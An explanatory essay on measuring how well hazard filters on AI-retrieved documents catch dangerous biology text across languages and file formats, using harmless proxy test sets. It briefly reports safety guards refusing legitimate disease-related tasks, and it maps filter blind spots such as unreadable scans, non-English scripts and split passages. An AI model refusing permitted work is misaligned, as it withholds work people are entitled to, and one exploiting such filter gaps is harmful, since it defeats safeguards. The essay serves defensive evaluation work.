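# Measuring how well hazard filters work across languages and file formats without building dangerous test sets

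## What a hazard filter on retrieved documents does, and what recall means

Many AI systems now answer using text they retrieve as well as what they learned in training. A chatbot with a search tool, or an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps), can fetch web pages, open files and read the output of other programs. Some of the text it can fetch is dangerous, such as a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen spread more easily. A hazard filter is a classifier, or a chain of classifiers, that blocks documents containing dangerous technical information before a model reads them. People who rely on such a filter will want to know what share of hazardous documents it catches, and whether that share is the same for a scanned report in Hindi as for a web page in English. This is difficult to measure because the obvious test material is the same dangerous text that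 the filter is meant to block.

### Why the model's own safeguards leave a gap

Developers commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is imperfect even against plain requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an agent launched in July 2025, reports that the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of hard prompts from red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Retrieval adds a further difficulty because a request that looks harmless can return a hazardous document, and the model has that text in its input before it starts writing.

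In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) represent an AI search engine as M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R, where the model M receives the user's query Q followed by the search results S(Q) and produces the response R. They queried seven commercial AI search engines about 100 malicious websites and rated 47% of the responses as risky; 34% directly cited the harmful content. The results show that commercial products pass on harmful material they retrieve, but the sites were phishing pages, malware and the like, so the figures don't estimate how often text about weapons gets through.

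Removing dangerous facts from a model's training data does not necessarily stop the model from using them when they appear in its prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after deleting documents about "biothreat proxy" topics, meaning fairly harmless biology closely related to weapons-relevant knowledge. The resulting models knew little about these topics and resisted learning them through 10,000 steps of retraining on the deleted material. The researchers then generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (open-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book test. A second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered the open-book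 scores, but no model withstood open-book questions combined with retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues argue, however, that if the model can find a page with a search tool, so can a person, and the model then adds little. This is persuasive for a page near the top of the results, but less so for an agent that finds obscure sources. Evaluators from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent before launch, reported that its accurate citations and web addresses made information in obscure publications easier to access. The argument is also weaker when the page is in a language that the model can read but the user can't.

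### From the web address to the decision

Software can screen an AI system's text at several points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a software library for such checks, distinguishes input rails (on the user's message), retrieval rails (on documents and pieces of documents), dialog rails, execution rails (on tool calls and their results) and output rails. Here, a hazard filter is a retrieval rail, or an execution rail when a tool call returns the document. NVIDIA notes that input and output rails are the most common. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a commercial filter that evaluates user inputs and model responses, but doesn't specify whether a retrieved passage counts as an input. A filter that does well on prompts may never be run on retrieved documents, which are longer and messier than prompts.

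It helps to follow one document, a scanned PDF in Hindi, through the whole chain.

The system first fetches the file, and some protection is possible at this step. For example, OpenAI restricts ChatGPT agent from navigating to certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. But blocking a list of sites does not stop the system from fetching a hazardous file from an ordinary university server.

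Next, software identifies the file's format and language. It has to recognise that the file is a PDF, that its pages are images with no text layer, and that the writing is Hindi. A mistake sends the file to the wrong tool. For example, an extractor that looks for a text layer in a scan may return an empty string without reporting an error.

Text extraction then turns the file into text for the classifier. Scans need optical character recognition, in which software identifies letters in an image, and recordings need speech recognition.

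The system splits long text into passages, partly because classifiers accept only a limited length and partly because retrieval products already work with passages. AWS's managed knowledge bases, for example, return up to five passages per query by default (*Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*). O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data with a classifier that reads at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A drawback of splitting is that a procedure that is plainly dangerous as a whole may look routine in each of its parts.

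Filters often start with a check that takes little compute and run a heavier one only on the documents that remain. O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of 6,178 scientific terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining documents, passed without further examination. In the two-stage version of the filter, a trained classifier examined the rest. Both the corpus and the terms were in English. A Hindi document written in Devanagari script would match almost nothing on such a list, so it would pass without reaching the classifier, however good the classifier was.

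Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and blocks the document or lets it through. It also needs a rule for files it could not read. If it lets them through, every hazardous file that an earlier step failed to read becomes a miss. The miss is dangerous when the model can read the file another way, for example by viewing the page as an image while the classifier receives an empty string. If the system blocks unreadable files, it loses harmless scans along with the hazardous ones.

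### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that a filter screens 10,000 retrieved documents, of which 100 are truly hazardous (the numbers are invented).

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, also 1% here. The threshold is the classifier score above which the system blocks a document. Lowering it moves documents from the "not flagged" row to the "flagged" row in both columns, so recall and the false positive rate both rise.

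Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so neither changes with the proportion of hazardous documents, provided that the documents within each column stay of the same kind. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on that proportion. In a million documents of which 100 are hazardous, the same filter would still catch 80, but it would also flag 9,999 harmless ones, and its precision would be below 1%. On a test set that is half hazardous, its precision would be almost 99%. O'Brien and colleagues measured their list of terms on two test mixtures, the second with added web documents. Recall on proxy documents stayed at 98%, while precision fell from 58% to 44%.

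A high false positive rate can make a filter unusable even if its recall is high. Luo and colleagues built a defence for AI search that dealt with about 83% of the high-risk responses in their tests, but it also labelled 34.42% of benign web addresses as malicious.

Reports of recall should therefore state the threshold, which developers choose in different ways. OpenAI set a minimum recall for one of its classifiers and chose the threshold that achieved it. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold, 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data for the final phase of training. Neither method guarantees the same recall in another language, where the classifier may give equally dangerous text lower scores.

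### Why one weak stage limits the whole chain

A chain blocks a hazardous document only if every stage does its part. The recall of the chain is therefore a product:

recall of the chain = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is the share of hazardous documents that the first stage handles correctly, and each later r is the share its stage handles correctly among the hazardous documents the previous stage passed on. Text extraction counts as correct if the text is legible enough to classify. In an invented example for scanned PDFs, format identification has a value of 0.98, text extraction 0.60 and the classifier 0.95, which gives a product of 0.56. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 0.59, because 41% of the hazardous scans never reach the classifier in readable form. Measuring the classifier on clean text also gives the wrong factor, because the text it receives in use contains character recognition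 errors.

ChatGPT agent runs two classifiers in sequence, and OpenAI published figures for both. A fast topical classifier determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor determines which part of OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats the response falls into and whether the user may see it.

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and generated text that represented production traffic, with synthetic labels (biology or not biology), and chose a threshold with a recall of at least 0.95. Measured recall was 0.960 and precision was 0.737. For the reasoning monitor, it built a deliberately hard test set that included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.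 Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor's recall was 0.838 and its precision was 0.647. A false alarm from the topical classifier leads to a second check, while one from the monitor blocks a legitimate answer.

Multiplying the two recalls gives about 0.80, which illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a reliable estimate of the recall of OpenAI's system. The 0.960 is the recall on biology content of every sort, most of it presumably harmless, and a text on enhancing a virus is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average item in that set. The 0.838 comes from a set built partly from the monitor's own past failures, so its recall on ordinary hazardous requests is probably higher. Both points suggest that 0.80 is too low for the traffic OpenAI had in mind.

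Even if both figures came from one set of hazardous items, their product would equal the chain's recall only if the two classifiers' misses were independent. The chain's recall would be 0.798 if they missed entirely different items, and 0.838 if the monitor also missed everything the topical classifier missed. The formula therefore requires running the monitor only on items the topical classifier has passed on, which removes this ambiguity.

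A larger reservation is that these figures may not apply to retrieved documents at all. OpenAI states that the system runs on all of the agent's traffic, at several phases of each turn, and that it scans "user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output". A tool call is normally the request the model sends, such as a search query or a page address. The page that comes back is a tool result, which OpenAI's list does not mention. FAR.AI, an outside group that spent 40 hours attacking the agent, observed that the agent's safety mechanisms relied heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, so the system may scan more than the list mentions. OpenAI also acknowledges that disallowed biology content could briefly appear in the agent's visible trajectory (the running display of its steps) before the system blocks the final answer.

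Based on the published evidence, this filter screens conversations, and its test examples came from prompts and generated text. Its recall on fetched documents is unknown, as is its recall by language. OpenAI describes a multilingual test, but it measured how well the model itself performed translated expert tasks, not the filter's recall.

### One average, many cells

A cell is one combination of language and format for which recall is reported, such as Hindi scanned PDFs. Overall recall averages the cells' recalls, weighted by the number of hazardous test documents in each, and those weights reflect what the testers found easiest to collect.

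Suppose a test set has 1,000 hazardous documents, of which 950 are English web pages and 50 are Hindi scans. A filter that caught every English page and no Hindi scans would have an overall recall of 95%, enough to meet the minimum that OpenAI set for its topical classifier. If it caught a more realistic 98% of the English pages, it would catch 931 documents, for an overall recall of 93.1%. A second filter that catches 885 English pages and 46 Hindi scans has the same overall recall, so that figure alone doesn't show that the second filter catches 92% of the Hindi scans while the first catches none.

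A filter's lowest recall across combinations of language and file type matters more than its average, because a person looking for a gap can choose both and will find the worst combination by trying a few. The average is a fair measure for accidental encounters with hazardous text if 95% of real traffic is English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, notes that attacks on models can likewise exploit any language, even one with little ordinary use. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by category of harm, and warns against relying only on one aggregate score. It also reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to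 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Safety performance can be worse in languages other than English, but the Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it, or both are responsible. Testing the filter separately from the model would settle this for any given product.

### Why the test set is itself a hazard

Harmless documents are enough to measure the false positive rate, because that rate uses only the harmless column of the table. Recall uses the hazardous column, so measuring it requires documents known to be hazardous.

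People disagree about which documents count as hazardous. *BioTIER* (2026), a proposed benchmark for refusals by models, responds to the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information by sorting biological content into three tiers. Models would withhold rare knowledge tied to catastrophic risks from everyone, share broader dual-use material with verified researchers, and freely answer questions about benign or near-boundary biology. OpenAI's taxonomy counts as high-risk any meaningful help with modifying or propagating a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine. A vaccine laboratory's protocol could be a positive under one labelling policy and a negative under another, so the same filter would have a different recall under each.

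The test documents remain dangerous after they are labelled. The Frontier Model Forum notes that test items can contain operational details and attack pathways that would help someone cause harm if they leaked. Some may also fall under export controls, such as the United States' International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations, which limit who may handle them and in which country. Both problems grow with each added language or format, and a hundred hazardous documents in ten languages and five formats become 5,000 hazardous files. Each language also brings in translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms that may not have been vetted for such content. The Forum holds that each language needs people with both native fluency and expertise in the weapons domain. Few people have both, and export rules may bar some of them from seeing the text.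 Developers increasingly keep such test sets private, so each added language requires more handling protocols and more cleared staff.

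## Choosing harmless documents that can stand in for hazardous ones

A proxy set consists of labelled test documents that are harmless but should exercise the filter as hazardous ones would. Measuring recall with these documents is awkward because a filter that lets one through may have made the right decision. A proxy set gives a recall figure only if its documents belong to a class that the filter or stage being tested is supposed to catch. Testers can arrange this by testing a stage meant to catch a wider class than hazardous documents, such as everything about biology, or by changing the filter's target from the dangerous class to a harmless one. Otherwise, they can still measure the share of proxy documents the filter flags, but that share isn't recall.

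### Ordinary biology text

Many filters begin with a stage that only decides whether a document is about biology. A textbook chapter on cell division is a true positive for that stage, so testers can use ordinary biology documents and leave the filter as it runs in the product. They collect biology documents in the forms the system retrieves, such as papers, laboratory manuals, suppliers' pages and forum threads, and add documents on other subjects. People label each document by topic, and the testers run the set through the first stage alone. The stage's recall on biology is the share of biology documents it passes on for closer inspection. OpenAI measured this kind of recall for its topical classifier, using prompts and generated text.

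The documents should vary in how much of their text is biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a study of filters that remove medical text from training data, Rathi and Radford (2026) counted the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. About 23% of the pages had none, about 40% were up to a tenth medical, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. A classifier that judged whole pages marked only 18% as medical, and about half of the tokens in those pages were not medical. Retrieved documents are probably just as mixed, with the relevant procedure in one section of a long page. A proxy set of textbook chapters would leave such pages out and overstate recall.

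Recall on ordinary biology may be lower than recall on hazardous text, as is probably true of OpenAI's classifier. For other filters it could be higher, because a dangerous document may be little more than a table of incubator settings, with almost no biological vocabulary. Ordinary biology is also unsuitable for measuring the recall of some first stages. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filter to keep general biology, so testing their list of terms on such papers measures its false positive rate.

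### A harmless subject in place of the dangerous one

If testers can retrain the filter, they can replace the dangerous subject with a harmless one. They keep the same type of classifier, labeling method and rule for setting the threshold, but change the target from, say, weapons-relevant virology to medicine. Medical text is public and plentiful, so the test set can be large and include real examples of what the retrained filter is meant to catch.

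Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They defined it mostly by the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. Their definition includes diagnosis and treatment, medical devices, human physiology, virology and medical genetics, and it excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. They wanted to remove medicine while keeping the rest of biology, much as a developer would want to remove dangerous biology while keeping the rest.

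Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, labelled whole documents. To label single tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a certain kind of text. One model described every feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the descriptions related to medicine. The researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, leaving 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one feature, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

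They trained the classifiers on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers, and tested them on web pages. They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 and the document classifier 0.941. An F1 score of 0.941 can occur with any recall from 0.89 to 1, so it can't replace a recall figure. Rathi and Radford also set the threshold to maximise F1, which weights precision and recall equally, whereas a hazard filter's operator may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

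Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same proxy for a related purpose in *DETER*. Their method filters medical documents out of the training data and, during training, also pushes the model away from some of the documents it removed. They used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to sort 50,000 web documents into five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology and other. They told the model to judge each document by its subject rather than its vocabulary, and took the majority of five answers. On 300 documents they labelled by hand, the model's F1 was 0.89. The classifier they then trained on its labels had an F1 of 0.78.

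That classifier had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it would give a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative 98% of the time. At the strict threshold Glarou and Jaggi used to choose documents for the second part of their method, its precision was 0.94 but its recall was only 0.51. They had good reason to favour precision, because a general document chosen by mistake would damage the model's general abilities. If it were used as a hazard filter at that threshold, however, the classifier would miss about half of its targets, and a reader could not tell this from the AUROC.

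Both teams used nearly the same definition of medicine, but their document classifiers had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.78. The classifiers, labels and test documents all differed, and the published figures don't show which caused the gap. An F1 score measured on a stand-in subject therefore doesn't carry over to another team's filter, even for the same subject.

Errors in the labels also make measured recall less reliable. Suppose 100 test documents carry the positive label and ten of those labels are wrong. A perfect filter would flag the other 90, and the testers would report a recall of 90%. If a language model labels both the training and test documents, a classifier may learn the model's mistakes, and the test would then count them as correct. Having experts label a few hundred test documents by hand, as Glarou and Jaggi did to check their annotator, gives an estimate of how often the labels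 are wrong.

Both studies filter training data, which a model reads once among billions of other tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also judged their filters by how much a model learned about medicine after training on the filtered text. For their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), removing medical tokens was equivalent to cutting the computing power spent on medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. These results don't convert into recall on retrieved documents, because a training-data filter can miss some documents and still keep the model from learning much, whereas a model can read the whole of any page that a retrieval filter misses.

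Glarou and Jaggi state that their experiments, on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, do not establish that the trends they found extend to genuinely hazardous capabilities or to other subjects. Their caution concerns how well models resist relearning a subject, but it applies to filters too. Separating medicine from biology may well be easier than separating hazardous virology papers from harmless ones, because medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, while the virology papers share a subject and differ in whether they would help someone cause harm. Retraining also produces a copy of the filter, so the test evaluates the design and not the classifier in use.

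### Public material close to the hazard

Testers who can't retrain the filter can use published material closely related to hazardous material. The best-known source is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Its biology questions cover six areas, including reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence), viral vectors and the history of bioterrorism. The questions test a model's knowledge, so they aren't useful for testing a document filter. But the benchmark's creators also compiled 24,453 papers containing the relevant knowledge from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, and 66,360 papers on general biology. Researchers can apply for access to the first collection.

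O'Brien and colleagues used these collections as test data for their training-data filter. The near-hazard papers were the positives, and the negatives came mainly from general biology, along with texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law. Since almost all of the positives were scientific papers, the researchers had a small language model rewrite each one as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on. They also collected about 75,000 web documents and had a larger model label them.

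Anyone who needs variety in genre can copy the rewriting step, but should apply it equally to both classes. In the training data, 68% of the positives were machine rewrites, compared with 14% of the negatives, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising machine-written text. The test data had a smaller imbalance of the same kind.

O'Brien and colleagues extracted their list of terms from near-hazard papers and tested it on other papers from the same collection. The reported recall of 98% therefore shows that the list recognises papers similar to those it came from, but doesn't show how well it would recognise a hazardous forum post.

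The other qualification is that O'Brien and colleagues labelled only web documents that the list had already flagged, so a web document that the list missed could not appear in the test. Their results are consistent with this. Recall was 98.02% on the WMDP material alone, and adding the 1,027 web positives in the test data, if the list caught them all, would raise it to 98.21%, the combined figure they report. The web documents therefore helped measure precision but not recall. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar difficulty, because the classifier that filtered their training data also sorted some of their test documents, so the test may share the filter's blind spots. Testers can avoid the problem by including a random sample of material that the filter has passed, labelled by people or an unrelated model.

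The choice of negatives also affects measured precision. WMDP excluded general biology papers with keywords from the topics of its biosecurity questions. That removes many of the harmless papers a filter is most likely to flag by mistake, so it should make precision look better than it would be in use. Even so, the reported figures imply that the term list flagged roughly 6,900 of the 12,900 harmless documents in the WMDP test data. Any two of its terms are enough to flag a document, and a published sample includes "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" and "immunodeficient mice", which are common in ordinary laboratory work.

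If a filter is meant to block this near-hazard material, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter was, the share of papers it flags is its recall. A filter with a narrower policy might correctly pass most of these papers. Developers have had access to the papers since 2024 and may have trained their filters on some of them. Testers should ask the developer about this before trusting a high score.

| Study (all filter training data) | What counted as positive | Who or what labelled it | Score of the filter |
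|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, list of terms | Near-hazard biology papers and rewrites; web documents on the same topics | WMDP's experts for papers, a language model for web documents | Recall 98%; precision 58% on WMDP material, 44% with web documents |
| Rathi and Radford, tokens | Medical words and phrases | Features inside a language model | F1 0.894 |
| Rathi and Radford, documents | Medical documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 0.941 |
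| Glarou and Jaggi, documents | Medical documents | Qwen3-30B, majority of five answers | F1 0.78; recall 0.51 and precision 0.94 at a stricter threshold |

### Text generated from written rules

A language model can also write the proxy set. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on examples of permitted and forbidden content that a model generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For a harmless proxy set, testers write rules that forbid something innocuous but have the same structure as the real policy. If the real rule forbids workable instructions and allows history and news, the harmless rule could forbid workable instructions for brewing beer and allow pub reviews and articles about brewing history or beer tax.

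This approach suits a second stage that reads a document against a written policy, because testers can swap the policy without retraining anything. Wu and Wei (2026) built one of the test sets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* in a similar way. Each piece of content appeared twice, once with a policy clause it violates and once with a clause it does not, and the classifier had to decide whether the content violated the clause. Because the content is identical, a classifier can't succeed by learning that some texts look bad.

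Generated text is cheap to produce, and the testers know the intended label in advance. They also control the mixture, and can ask for 200 documents in which the forbidden instructions take up one paragraph of a long page. But the model will make some mistakes, so a person should read a sample to check whether the documents break or follow the rule as intended. Generated text also tends to be more uniform and better organised than what people put on the web. The permitted and forbidden documents should come from the same model with similar instructions, or the filter will be able to tell them apart by style. If the developer trained the filter on text generated from the same rules, a test on more such text will be too easy.

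Testers have to keep the forbidden class harmless. If they ask a model to write examples under the real policy, it may produce real hazards, and the test set would then need the same protection as any other dangerous material.

### Documents with the decisive details changed

Another option is for an expert to take a real hazardous document, or one close to it, and delete the quantities, conditions and names that make it dangerous or replace them with invented ones. The result keeps the structure, length and vocabulary of a real protocol, which ordinary biology writing and generated text may lack.

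O'Brien and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, but to train models rather than test a filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the near-hazard papers. In one, it made changes meant to escape a non-expert's notice, and in the other it altered the text radically and added a lot of school-level cell biology. The researchers hoped that models trained on the false papers would know less about the subject, but these models often scored higher on the proxy questions. They suspect that the papers still attuned the models to biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the tests. They also doubt that altering each paper separately could teach a model a coherent set of false beliefs.

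Altered papers still read as biology, so they make good positives for a topical first stage. Their correct label for the second stage is unclear. If the filter should block only text that would help someone, a protocol with false quantities is harmless and the filter might correctly pass it. But a filter can't run laboratory checks on every quantity, and its policy may require it to block anything that looks like a usable protocol. Testers have to decide which behaviour they want before they look at the results. If they can't decide, they can still use the share of documents flagged to compare two versions of the same documents, such as web pages and scans of them.

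Altering the documents carries its own risk. O'Brien and colleagues began with published papers, so a detail that survived the rewriting did little harm. If the original is truly hazardous, the expert has to work on it in a controlled environment, and a second expert should check that the remaining text doesn't help a reader work out the original details. The list of changes needs protection too, since it shows which details matter.

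### Harmless text that resembles harm

Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a chatbot refuses harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Testers can check a hazard filter in a similar way, using harmless documents full of alarming words, such as news reports of an outbreak, the text of an arms-control treaty, a farm's biosecurity manual, a vaccine leaflet and a guide to removing computer viruses. They run the documents through the whole, unmodified filter and count how many it blocks.

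A set of harmless look-alikes measures only the false positive rate on hard cases, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. It is still worth building because it shows how many more look-alikes a filter would flag at a lower threshold. Its results shouldn't be quoted as the filter's general false positive rate, since most retrieved pages don't resemble hazards.

### When the filter reacts to words

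With any of these proxy sets, the filter may react to words that are common in hazardous documents and ignore what the documents explain. If those words appear in the proxy set's positives but rarely in its negatives, such a filter will score well just by recognizing the words.

Wu and Wei studied how probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect things like harmful requests, improve with more labelled examples. They found that on many public safety datasets the words alone give away the label. On some of them, a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters was already near its best possible score after 32 labelled examples. A test that easy can't distinguish a good filter from a poor one.

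Before using a proxy set, testers can check whether word counts alone are enough to classify its documents. They train a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a document and ignores their order, on half of the set and test it on the other half. If it predicts the labels about as well as the filter does, the set can't show whether the filter relies on a document's content or only on its word counts.

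Wu and Wei address this problem with minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that share every word except the ones that decide the label. In one of their sets, a request about printing passable banknotes at home is paired with one in which "stage money" replaces "twenty pound". They generated the requests with a language model from 31 public collections of harmful prompts. During generation, they tracked words that kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, such as "never", and had later pairs use them on the other side. Otherwise, a word the model happened to favour in harmful requests would have become a new clue to the label.

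Even with large models, the probes had room for improvement on the resulting sets. On pairs of true and false statements, with a million labelled examples, their AUROC rose from 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 on one with 72 billion. These probes monitor statements, prompts and conversations. In the set closest to retrieved documents, each request is hidden inside a tool output, an email or a web page, but the labels mark whether the hidden request is harmful, not whether the page contains dangerous technical information.

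The medical proxy makes it easy to create such pairs for a document filter. Glarou and Jaggi count human medicine as positive and veterinary medicine as negative, so testers could take a page on treating pneumonia in a child and change the patient to a calf, along with anything else needed to keep the page plausible. Both versions contain words like "fever", "dose" and "infection", so a filter that counts medical words will give them similar scores.

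Recall alone doesn't show this failure, even on pairs. If a filter flagged 95 of 100 positive versions and 90 of the 100 negative ones, its recall would be 95%, but it would get at most ten pairs right by flagging the positive and passing the negative. Testers should report the share of pairs that the filter gets right along with its recall.

A filter's reliance on particular words matters especially when comparing languages and formats, because a filter that depends on English vocabulary will miss Hindi pages and scans with garbled technical terms. A proxy set with obvious English cues would not reveal this problem.

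The same fault causes false alarms. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, reports a test in which guards (safety filters placed around a model) refused legitimate tasks that named a disease. The evidence is the company's own, and its customers would benefit from more permissive guards, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the finding fits with the low precision in O'Brien and colleagues' results, and any developer can check for the fault by adding a disease name to documents that their filter currently passes.

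### Choosing proxies for a two-stage filter

Suppose a team runs a topical classifier, followed by a monitor that checks the remaining documents against a written policy. The team wants to measure each stage's performance on English web pages before testing other combinations of language and file format. It needs more than one proxy set, because the two stages should flag different documents.

| Part of the filter | Proxy set | Change to the filter | What the score means |
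|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Ordinary biology, near-hazard papers, altered protocols | None | Recall on biology |
| Monitor's ability to apply a rule | Minimal pairs on medicine, or text generated from harmless rules | Swap the policy | Recall on a harmless target |
| Monitor as it runs | Near-hazard papers, altered protocols | None | Share flagged, for comparing versions of a document |
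| Both stages together | Harmless look-alikes | None | False positive rate on hard cases |

The team starts with the topical classifier. Suppose it passes on 480 of 500 ordinary biology pages (96%) and 297 of 300 near-hazard papers (99%). The rate for the papers is probably the better guide to hazardous papers, since the subject is closer. The lower rate for the more varied pages suggests the classifier may miss documents with little biological vocabulary, so the team should read the 20 misses. If most of them are tables or long pages with one relevant paragraph, the classifier probably has the same trouble with hazardous documents of that kind.

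To test the monitor, the team swaps in a policy that forbids human medicine and runs the minimal pairs. If the monitor flags 85% of the positive versions and passes most of the negative ones, that is good evidence that it can apply a written policy to a page's content. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.85 gives 0.84, which may help with planning but isn't the filter's recall on hazards, because it combines recall on near-hazard biology with recall on medicine. If the monitor is a trained classifier with no written policy to swap, the team has to retrain a copy on medicine, and the result is weaker evidence about the version in use.

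The team then puts the real policy back and runs the near-hazard papers and the altered protocols through the monitor. If it flags 60% of them, the team can't tell whether that is too few, because some of the papers may deserve to pass. The figure becomes useful when the team makes a second version of each document, in another language or format, and compares the results. If the monitor flags only 30% of the new versions, something about them has caused the drop, because the content hasn't changed. The team would still need a few real hazards to test whether a drop on harmless documents predicts a similar drop on real ones. Marker files, which are harmless files containing a string that the filter is set to flag, can show whether the text reaches the classifiers at all.

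None of these sets tests whether the monitor, under its real policy, recognises the details that make a document dangerous, because the testers chose or altered the documents so that they lack those details. The gap is probably widest for the rare knowledge that *BioTIER* would withhold from everyone. A monitor that passes every test in the table could still let through a short, plainly worded note about an obscure technique, because the note may contain no alarming terms and the monitor would have to recognise its significance to block it.

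## Translating a test set into other languages

A team that has measured its filter on English web pages can translate the same pages to estimate how much recall changes in another language, such as Hindi. The team chooses the languages, translates the documents, checks that each one keeps its meaning and label, and adds documents written by native speakers. It then runs each translation and its English original through the filter.

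Most of the evidence on how these steps go wrong comes from studies of guards that screen chatbots' prompts and responses, or from tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. None of the studies below tested a filter on retrieved documents. They are a good guide to which errors to look for, but those errors may be larger or smaller in a document filter.

### Choosing the languages

The Frontier Model Forum recommends sorting languages into tiers, since nobody can test all of them in depth. The top tier would get a full evaluation and include languages chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of threat actors, the resources available, and a spread of language families and scripts. A second tier would get a basic evaluation. Languages with little digital text ("low-resource" languages) would get a minimum safety check and some research funding.

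For a filter on retrieved documents, the language of the documents matters more than the language of the users, because someone who writes in English can receive a page in Russian. Testers can choose languages by counting how many of the pages their system fetches are in each one, then add languages with a large technical literature. They should also ask the developer which languages the filter was trained on and include some others.

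In *CultureGuard* (2025), Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA trained versions of a guard model on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each version on 17. The average F1 score on prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. They conclude that a moderately varied training set is enough for a guard to work in languages it has never seen. But the 17 test languages include the training languages, so only five were new to the version trained on twelve. All of the test languages also have plenty of text on the web, so the result is weak evidence of how guards perform in low-resource languages.

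Translated test sets also need to account for script. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, and a filter may handle that much worse than Devanagari. The simplest approach is to treat the two as separate languages when defining cells.

### Machine translation, professional translation and native writing

Machine translation is the cheapest method. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built training and test data for a guard model covering 17 languages. They used two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to produce 1.47 million machine-translated training examples. For the 29,000 test examples, they used GPT-4o, a more capable commercial model, in a multi-step process.

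Most teams cannot have a whole test set professionally translated into many languages. A proxy set of 500 documents of 800 words each contains 400,000 words, so translating it into ten languages produces about 4 million. At 2,500 words per translator per day, that takes 1,600 working days. A team could instead have professionals translate 100 of the documents into each language, which takes 320 working days, and machine-translate the rest.

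Native writing produces the most realistic text, but it costs more per document because the writer needs to know the subject as well as the language. For a topical first stage, testers can often avoid this expense by collecting ordinary biology pages already written in the language, such as lecture notes or leaflets for farmers.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Low | Often follows English wording; technical terms may be wrong | Low if the team runs the translation model itself; an outside service receives the whole set |
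| Professional translation | High | Better, but still shaped by the English original | Every translator and agency sees the documents |
| Native writing to order | Highest | Best | Every writer sees only the documents they wrote |
| Pages already on the web | Low, apart from labelling | Best for ordinary biology | The filter may have trained on the same pages |

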